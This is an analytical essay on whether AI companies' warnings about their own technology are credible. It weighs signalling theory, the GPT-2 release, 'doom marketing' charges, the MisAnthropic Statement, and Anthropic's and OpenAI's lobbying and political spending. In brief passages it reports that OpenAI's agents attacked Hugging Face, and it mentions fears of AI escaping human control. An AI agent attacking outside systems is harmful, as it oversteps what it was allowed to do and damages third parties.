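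However, the argument from silence depends on conditions that often fail for AI. The information has to be checkable. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because nobody can say what "best" means. "Industry-leading safety" has the same problem. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided not to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. That decision is weaker evidence than hiding a bad result would be, because the institute had no result to publish. It is still some evidence, because a company that expects to do badly has more reason to avoid a test.

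Disclosure must also be possible without serious harm. A company that found a new way to attack power stations should keep the details to itself, so an honest company and a dishonest one might both stay silent, and a reader could learn very little from their silence.

Finally, readers have to be suspicious enough of what companies leave out. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders could choose whether to reveal private information. They revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough when senders revealed nothing, unless they got repeated feedback about what the senders had withheld. People who read AI companies' safety claims rarely get such feedback, because the companies don't usually publish later what they left out. When a company publishes a result for one model but not for the next, the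 safest course is to ask for the missing result by name.

### When a cost makes a statement believable

The expense of making a statement isn't enough to show that a company means it. In *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), employers can't tell productive workers from less productive ones, but they can see how much education each has. In Spence's example, employers pay 2 to workers they believe to be productive and 1 to the others. Education is harder for the less productive workers, so each unit costs them 1, compared with 0.5 for the productive workers.

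Suppose employers pay 1 more to workers who have 1.5 units of education. Less productive workers don't get that education because it would cost them 1.5, more than the raise. Productive workers do, because it costs them only 0.75. Employers can then use education to identify the productive workers, even though in this example it teaches them nothing useful. If it cost both groups 0.75, everyone would get it and employers couldn't use it to tell the groups apart.

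An AI company's safety budget is weak evidence of care by itself, because a careless company with the same revenue could spend the same amount and advertise it. Giving outside evaluators real access is better evidence, because a company with bad practices risks exposure, while a company with good ones mainly loses time and some secrecy. This difference shrinks if the company can redact damaging findings. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal successfully without doing what it stands for.

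CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals slightly differently, as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down or breaks its word. This can meet Spence's condition, because only a company that plans to break its promise expects the loss. CSET's examples include public commitments to test models, investment in testing facilities, and long-running verification that the sender pays for over time. The facilities seem the easiest to fake, because the company has spent the money whether or not anyone uses them properly.

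Concern for its reputation can also give a company a reason to be accurate. Spence studied job seekers because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for accuracy, and noted that people who expect to return have a reason to report truthfully now. AI companies return to the market with every new model. But inaccurate claims will hurt a company's reputation only if somebody goes back to check them, and a company about to raise tens of billions of dollars may care more about the immediate effect of a statement than about its credibility next year.

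### Asking whose interest a statement is against

A warning that upsets customers may not be a statement against interest, because it may please everyone else who hears it. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied a speaker who addresses two groups at once. One of their examples is a firm that wants lenders to think it is profitable and its union to think it isn't. Neither group could believe what the firm told it privately, since the firm would be tempted to exaggerate its profits to lenders and understate them to the union. When both groups hear the same claim, these temptations counteract each other, and the firm may tell the truth.

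Whether a firm's public statement about its profits is credible depends on the sum of what it gains and loses by telling the truth. Suppose, for illustration, that a profitable firm gains 3 when lenders learn the truth instead of being misled, and loses 1 when the union does. An unprofitable firm loses 1 with lenders and gains 3 with the union. Either firm gains 2 overall from honesty, so the public statement is credible. But if a profitable firm would lose 4 when its union learned the truth, it would do better to claim to be unprofitable, and nobody could rely on what it said.

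A second audience can also make a speaker less honest. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that would be candid with investors if they were the only audience, but not when a potential rival is listening. *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that the results change when the speaker can prove its statements. The speaker may then reveal everything to each group in private and still withhold information in public. A company that publishes none of its test data therefore isn't necessarily hiding a bad result from the regulator, because it may have shown the regulator all the data privately.

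Suppose a chief executive says that the company's new model could help criminals shut down hospitals. The warning may help the company with investors, lawmakers and recruits, even if some hospitals cancel their contracts and admirers cite the cancellations as proof of sincerity. The warning could easily be true, but its ratio should be lower than the 15 in the earlier example, because the company might well have said the same thing about a less dangerous model.

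To test whether a statement is really against the speaker's interest, a reader can list everyone likely to hear it, ask what each group would do if it believed the statement, and judge whether the speaker would lose overall. The reader should then ask whether the speaker would have anything to gain from making the statement if it were false. A company's admission that it left its monitoring off for three months passes easily, because customers, insurers, regulators and rivals could all use it against the company, and it doesn't make the product look more powerful.

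When a company admits that its safety monitoring was off, the admission is excellent evidence of the failure, even if a newspaper was about to publish the story. But in that case it is poor evidence that the company is candid, since the company could no longer keep the failure secret.

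## Testing the argument that warnings are marketing

When an AI company calls its own technology dangerous, many people assume that it is advertising. Critics call this "doom marketing", which Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) explains as Anthropic "hyping its own products as so good that they're bad". Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Warnings attract attention.
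2. Attention to a product's dangers advertises its power.
3. AI companies know this.
4. Therefore they issue warnings in order to advertise.
5. Therefore the warnings deserve little belief.

Warnings do attract attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction, and the heads of leading AI companies then called for a slowdown. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk over the following days.

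Whether a warning works as marketing depends on the danger it describes. A bank may want a model that can break into computer networks, but it is harder to see why a bank would buy a chatbot because its successors might kill everyone. Investors may reason differently, since they may see huge risks as a sign of huge returns.

Anthropic knows that danger can hold an audience's attention, because it has used danger in its own advertising. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes a television advertisement in which the company showed a burning house, a crowd being scanned by facial recognition and rows of tombstones. Altman said he had thought the advertisement was satire.

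A company can know that a warning will help sales without giving it for that reason. A pharmacist knows that talking about flu sells vaccines, but may talk about it because flu is going around. Even a company that warns purely for publicity may be telling the truth. A critic who rejects a warning because of its motive must also assume that the company would have been about as likely to issue it if it were false. In that case the warning would provide little evidence either way, and readers could still have good reason from other evidence to believe in the danger.

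The missing premise is about how companies behave, so their record can help test it. The case sceptics cite most often is seven years old.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text for several paragraphs, often coherently. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI published a version about a twelfth of that size and held back the larger ones. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, that it was worried people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, post abusive or faked content on social media, and automate spam and phishing. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hype while stopping others from reproducing its work.

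OpenAI released bigger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, along with what it and its partners had learned. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely higher than the 6.72 they gave a version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen people discussing misuse but had found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the model.

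That finding counts against the original fear, because people who wanted to misuse such a model had the means. The half-size version had been public since August, and its text was nearly as convincing as the full model's. Two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built and published their own copy of the full model that month, using about $50,000 worth of computing. But three months isn't long, and OpenAI could see only what people did in the open.

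OpenAI may have wanted the publicity. It had no product to sell in February 2019, but it set up a profit-seeking arm in March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. The dates alone don't show that this motive drove the decision.

Sceptics say OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it and nothing happened. That phrase came from headlines. OpenAI had written about concerns over malicious use and called its decision an experiment. Supporters of staged release see the episode as low-stakes practice for releasing more capable models. OpenAI was probably wrong about GPT-2, but the harms it listed did arrive a few years later, with better models. By 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than a thousand unreliable sites filled with AI-written articles.

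This matters for later warnings because some of the same people gave them. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, defended the staged release. Both later left to help found Anthropic. A reader can fairly count GPT-2 as one case in which they worried about a model that turned out mostly harmless. But it is only one case, and their 2019 claim was much more modest than people now remember.

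### Criti-hype

Critics, as well as companies, spread frightening claims about technology. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a seller's claims but presents them as alarming instead of appealing. For example, a critic who writes that a social network can control people's minds has accepted what the network tells its advertisers. Vinsel borrowed a related term, "wishful worries", from the historian David Brock for problems it would be nice to have, compared with the ones people actually face.

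Vinsel was writing about academics and journalists, who gain attention and grants from dramatic problems. Later writers have applied his term, "criti-hype", to companies that warn about their own products. It fits companies less well, because they don't need to repeat anyone else's claims and can find out whether their products work.

Critics can avoid criti-hype by checking whether the technology does what the seller says, and the check may show that it does. Someone who wrote in 2021 that AI agents were about to break into companies would have been engaging in criti-hype, but by the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

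### The charge in 2026

The Associated Press report by Garance Burke, which ABC News carried in September, is the fullest news account of the marketing argument before the two companies' planned share sales. Burke suggested that the companies' warnings could bring them political influence ahead of the US midterm elections and money from the share sales. *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), a longer extract in Hürriyet Daily News, includes the view of Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, that the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors. Rolfes also expected the largest companies to build a wall around the industry, "using the safety as the reason".

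Rolfes's second point is a different argument, about regulation and competitors rather than sales. David Sacks had earlier made the same kind of accusation against Anthropic, as 404 Media reported. The way to test this argument is to check lobbying records.

Anthropic told the AP that it had been calling for regulation for several years. If it was saying similar things before it had a listing to prepare, the listing can't fully explain its current statements. An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. That is also relevant, because a pause costs money. But the experts' suspicion would be just as reasonable if the companies were sincere, because it is based mainly on who stood to gain.

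Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that people were "once again" talking about existential risk while giving less priority to existing dangers, such as military systems that use AI to kill people. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has similarly said that Anthropic's safety policy has always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of ordinary harms, even though criminals have used Claude for fraud and to create malware.

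This could be true even if every warning about extinction is also true. A company can mislead the public by choosing which true things to talk about. But the argument doesn't describe Amodei's September essay very well, because that essay began with a hacking incident that had already happened.

Experiments have also tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which remained their greater worry. This is good evidence that the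 public can worry about both at once. The experiments didn't test how lawmakers or newspaper editors use their limited time, and Shoker's charge may be more about them.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published a three-sentence text, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI) could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that benefit it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

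Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, names the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, as the statement's organiser. But CAIS's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes CAIS as having "joined" a coalition. Six days later, its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that CAIS had led the statement. Readers who saw only the announcement could have thought CAIS was just one of many signatories.

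About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 had by 24 November. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the mathematician Peter Scholze, as well as people who usually oppose one another. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which wants AI development to stop, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants it to go as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

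Agreement among such different people is better evidence than agreement within one camp, because they are unlikely to share a bias. But many of them have no special knowledge of how Anthropic behaves, and some have something to gain. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, hosts open models that compete with Claude. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Hendrycks has advised xAI. The organisers also chose a date when the world's press was already writing about Anthropic. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because of their timing should, to be consistent, dismiss this statement too.

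Constantin summarises three charges that CAIS made in its announcement. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to stock-market investors as a core advantage. The second is that in February it weakened its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, by dropping promises to pause on its own. The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Readers can check each charge against documents, which makes the charges more useful than the slogan about safe companies. The wording also needs care, because the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes a line about curbing Anthropic's political influence that doesn't appear in the text on the statement's own site.

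None of the three charges implies that Anthropic's warnings are false. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair, accuses the company of having "two faces", but he believes its warnings and objects that it knows the danger and races anyway. "Safety branding" is close to the opposite of doom marketing, since a company that brands itself as safe is selling reassurance. A critic can accuse Anthropic of selling both fear of the technology and trust in itself, but the two accusations need different evidence.

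Anthropic's general answer to such criticism is what Amodei calls a "race to the top", the idea that a company building the strongest models responsibly raises the standard for everyone else. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) reports that he gave this answer in October, after Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked why anyone should trust the company. In September, when Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson told City AM that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The day after the statement appeared, Amodei said at the Nasdaq exchange that an obsession with safety had been "built into Anthropic's DNA from the start", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*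 (2026). These are routine reassurances that don't specifically address any of the three charges.

### Replies to the marketing argument

One of several good replies to the argument that warnings are marketing is that the worry is much older than the companies. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. So the companies didn't invent the fear to sell products, but they could still be using it to sell them. The fear's age also doesn't help us judge a specific claim about what a new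 model can do to a computer network.

Many researchers without shares in these companies are worried too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers about the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5%, and 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the question's wording. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and researchers may enjoy thinking that their field matters. Even so, the concern among independent researchers is the best reply to the marketing argument, because it gives readers some grounds for concern that don't depend on believing any company.

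The companies also spend money on safety, but much of that work improves their products, which makes the spending weaker evidence that they mean their warnings. A model that reliably follows instructions, for example, is easier to sell. Pausing training is more convincing, depending on the details. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that OpenAI had begun training a model "significantly more powerful" than Astra on 28 August. Less than three weeks later, Bourgeois cited a recent pause. To judge that pause, a reader would need to know which models OpenAI paused and for how long.

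Another reply is that no sensible company would invite regulation and lawsuits just for publicity. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control. In June, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) identified the problem as the government's power to shut the company down. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) traced the six months from a 19,000-word essay on AI's dangers to a shutdown by the White House. This sequence suggests that calling your product dangerous can be risky when the government takes notice, though it doesn't prove that the essay caused the shutdown. But calling for new federal rules carried fairly little risk in September 2026, because President Trump was dismissing talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" and showed little interest in passing any.

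Another reply to the argument is based on how executives' tone has changed. If warnings brought in money, executives should have warned more as they needed more money. For a while, they warned less instead. Altman said in 2023 that he didn't think people would go extinct and that things were going to be great. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on how well AI could turn out, in October 2024, while Anthropic was raising money. Executives at the biggest technology companies have mostly played down the danger. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, for example, compared AI to a microwave oven.

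But in 2026 the warnings grew louder again, just as Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares. One explanation is that the models had become more dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests. Another is that a company trying to stand out in a crowded market can profit from giving warnings that its rivals don't. The second explanation is also consistent with Huang's silence, because a reputation for caution is more valuable when few competitors have one.

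Even in 2026, Amodei didn't always choose the most frightening words. In September the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the MisAnthropic Statement, complains in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that Amodei evaded the question by changing the subject. That was also a poor way to market AI through fear, since Amodei could have simply said yes to a large audience.

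### How audiences react

The marketing argument depends on warnings helping to sell products, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Gioino argues that warnings reassure engineers, business buyers and investors, who see them as a sign of diligence, but put off the general public. She compares AI companies with airlines, which by the 1930s had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying or maintenance in advertisements, because these might make people think of a crash.

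The polls she cites show that the public is unhappy with AI, but not that warnings from executives are the reason. Nearly half of American adults under 30 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, and more than three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they trust it only rarely or sometimes. Amodei has blamed this unhappiness on the industry's failure to deliver enough of its promised benefits. That explanation is convenient for him because he gives a lot of warnings. It could be right, but so could the simpler explanation that people dislike what they have seen of AI.

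An experiment on ordinary products gives the marketing argument some support. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (2013), Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope showed people advertisements for products such as cigarettes, with or without a warning about side effects. The warning put people off when they expected to get the product soon, but it could make the product more attractive when there was a delay, apparently because people came to trust the advertisement more as the danger faded from their minds. Investors in an AI company are in a somewhat similar position, because the dangers it warns about may be years away. But a cigarette warning doesn't suggest that the cigarette is powerful, so the experiment doesn't test the central claim about AI.

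Researchers could test whether warnings work as marketing by showing corporate buyers or investors the same model with and without its maker's warning, and asking what they would pay. Until someone does this, the claims that fear helps sell AI and that it drives customers away are both plausible guesses.

### Telling publicity from information

The motive behind a warning is usually hidden, so readers can look at features that would differ between a warning meant to inform and one meant only to impress.

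Outsiders can check specific warnings. In 2019 OpenAI listed the uses it feared, so people knew what to look for, and the absence of misuse that November was informative. Clark told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips its makers, had already begun. It is hard to think of a result that would prove him wrong. A remark like that may be sincere, but its value as publicity doesn't depend on whether it is true.

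The timing of a warning is weaker evidence of motive than critics suppose, because fast-growing AI companies raise money so often that almost any announcement will fall close to a funding round. Bloomberg Law pointed out that Anthropic suggested a worldwide slowdown only days after it filed confidentially to go public in June, which does look convenient. Amodei's September warning came before a share sale, but it also came soon after the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, either of which could have prompted a sincere person to speak. Timing is most informative when the date is awkward for the speaker, as when a company reports a fault in the week it launches a product.

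A warning is easier to check when the company releases evidence with it. OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 with its warning, then larger versions, so other people could judge the model's text for themselves. Companies can't always release evidence safely, but they can give a dangerous method to testers who are free to report whether it works. If a company restricts a model and lets no outsiders examine it, the scarcity may make buyers want it more, and the public learns very little about whether the warning is justified.

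Finally, a reader can ask whether the company behaves as if it believes the warning. Soares argues that Anthropic doesn't act sensibly given what its own leaders believe. He says that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make building it seem necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, is more divided, and credits the company with sometimes doing good things "at substantial cost". We would expect a company to race to build a technology if it didn't believe the technology was dangerous, but also if it did and thought its rivals would be more careless, so the racing alone can't show whether Anthropic believes its warnings.

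Offers to slow down need the same care. Anthropic's June proposal depended on its global peers agreeing and on someone finding a way to enforce the deal. A company that didn't believe in the danger could have made the same offer, expecting never to have to keep it. It would be much harder to dismiss the warning as marketing if Anthropic held back a finished model for months and lost customers to competitors that kept selling theirs.

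## Comparing public statements with lobbying and political spending

Readers can compare a company's public position on AI rules with what it asks lawmakers to write into the relevant bill. Legislatures publish each version of a bill, and in California committee analyses also list supporters and opponents. The company's own letters on the bill are the most useful documents because they show which clauses it wanted to change. Nearly every AI company supports safety in general, so the differences are in details such as who enforces a rule and when penalties apply.

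Companies that lobby the US Congress file quarterly reports on how much they spent and which issues and bills they discussed, but they don't have to reveal whether they supported or opposed a bill. A company can also stay quiet while its trade association opposes a bill. Campaign-finance records show which politicians the company's leaders spent money to help or defeat. After collecting this information, a reader can ask whether someone who believed the company's public statement would have asked for what it requested in private.

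### SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 is a good bill to practise on because OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote letters about it on 21 August 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, submit to audits and keep the ability to shut down models under their control.

OpenAI (2024) told Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bill, that it supported his goal but opposed the bill. It argued that Congress should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was a little unfair, since OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules on chemical,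 biological and nuclear risks. The company also named three federal bills it supported, which would back a government AI safety institute, widen access to research computing and fund AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have obliged a developer to do anything, so the company was asking for federal rules in place of state ones without backing a binding federal rule.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists several amendments that Anthropic had requested a few weeks earlier. Anthropic wanted no penalties unless a violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, and no new state division for frontier models. It also wanted to remove criminal penalties and a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who bought large amounts of computing power. Lawmakers accepted many of its requests. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the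 bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It still objected to short deadlines for reporting incidents and to whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse.

In the same letter, Anthropic warned that serious misuse of AI might be one to three years away. That warning is hard to reconcile with asking the state to wait for harm, or something close to it, before penalising anyone. Anthropic explained that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so rigid rules might require the wrong ones. That argument is reasonable, but the change would also have reduced Anthropic's legal risk. Its objection to the whistleblower clause is even harder to reconcile with its calls for transparency.

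Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, according to ThePrint, and Meta said the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

### The regulatory-capture argument

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture, in which firms shape public rules to serve themselves. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said around the same time that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI.

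The best-known version came two years later, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about being "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

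Clark called this "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei issued a rebuttal, which Nolan (2025) covered in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. Amodei said startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also said Anthropic had supported the exemption in California's SB 53 for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and had proposed an early version of it.

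The exemption helps test the capture argument, because a company trying to capture regulation should support rules that burden its small rivals more than itself. Suppose a rule costs every developer $2 million a year. A startup with revenue of $10 million would spend 20% of it on compliance, while Anthropic, with about $35 billion, would spend less than 0.01%. A company that wanted this advantage would oppose exemptions. If developers with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt, the startup pays nothing. A rival just above that threshold would still pay 0.4% of its revenue, about 70 times Anthropic's share, so the exemption protects startups better than it protects medium-sized competitors.

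The four largest American developers have taken these positions on the main bills. New York's RAISE Act is a safety law for frontier developers. Federal pre-emption means that a national law overrides state laws.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Asked for amendments, then leaned in favour | Opposed | Objected | Objected |
| SB 53 (2025) | Supported | Urged California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Left opposition mostly to trade associations | Lobbied against it, then welcomed it once signed |
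| RAISE Act (2025) | Worried about early drafts, supported the final law | Supported the final law | Left opposition mostly to trade associations | Belonged to a group that opposed it |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI rules (2025) | Opposed | Wanted relief from state rules | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it |

Anthropic's record is poor evidence for Sacks's charge that it lobbies for too many rules. All three state bills put their heaviest duties on large developers, and Anthropic saw it as a point in SB 1047's favour that the bill would cover companies like itself while "largely exempting smaller players". When New York legislators passed the first version of the RAISE Act, Clark worried that its fines could hurt small companies. Lawfare finds the same concern throughout Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Most of the changes Anthropic sought to SB 1047 would have reduced the burden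 on every developer the bill covered. That better fits the MisAnthropic signatories' complaint that Anthropic lobbies to weaken safety bills.

A weaker version of the capture argument still holds, because a law that requires what a company already does costs that company little but costs lagging rivals more. Anthropic pointed out that SB 1047's safety plans resembled policies that it, Google and OpenAI had already adopted, and that some other companies had none. In 2024, though, the lagging companies included Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which had little need for the protection a startup might need.

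A size threshold doesn't help a large developer that publishes its models' weights, so readers also need a different test for Ng's complaint. They can check for duties that such a developer can't meet, such as shutting down copies other people have already downloaded. SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control, which removed much of that problem.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei went further in June 2026 and argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models. This power would constrain Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable, but it could also favour Anthropic if approval required so many lawyers and tests that only rich companies could get it. The threshold for needing approval would therefore matter a lot.

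The significance of a call for federal pre-emption depends on what the national law would contain. The ban on state AI regulation proposed in 2025 included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. OpenAI's June 2026 plan is more substantial. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes it as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. This is a real change from OpenAI's 2024 letter. Readers can check how far the change goes by seeing whether OpenAI would support keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

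### Campaign money

Much of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate it with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, using figures from the writer Molly White's tracker. Anyone can look up the races in White's *Election results*.

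Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on the condition that none of it went to elections, but money for a group's other work can still free its remaining funds for campaigning.

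The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a June Democratic primary for a New York House seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the defeat is weak evidence that voters disliked AI rules. It may still have frightened other lawmakers. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing politicians who push state rules as one aim of the industry's spending.

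The Bores race also exposed a gap between OpenAI's policy proposals and its president's political spending. In the same month that the company proposed building federal law out of state laws, a network that Brockman had helped to fund was trying to defeat Bores, who co-wrote one of those state laws. Brockman's donation was personal, and companies can't dictate their executives' politics. Even so, lawmakers would be unwise to judge what OpenAI wants from its policy papers alone. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but that comment was about the results and doesn't show whether he shared the aims.

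The networks were much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most the industry spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In Florida, Public First spent about $857,000 on the Republican Scott Singer, and Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won. Most of the Republicans that either network supported in close races lost. It was a good year for Democrats, so these results can't show which network's AI policy voters preferred.

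Claims of electoral success also need checking. Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, claimed to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that crypto and AI groups together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

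The public records are incomplete too. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. Totals for House and Senate races also leave out spending on state elections, for which Meta set up its own groups in 2025.

### Offers to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have a way to slow down or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Its conditions for a pause were that several leading developers in several countries stop on the same terms, and that each be able to verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). On its own, Anthropic offered only to study the problem and "take actions" towards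 a credible system, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that it didn't specify those actions. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies released new flagship models in the same fortnight as they published their warnings.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July and signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Fortune (2026) names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The AI Daily Brief points out that the employees signed as individuals, so the statement doesn't commit any company, including Anthropic, to anything.

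Anthropic promised to take only one of the three steps in Amodei's September essay on its own, the embedded evaluators. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would need the other companies and probably the government's help, while a global arrangement would need China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

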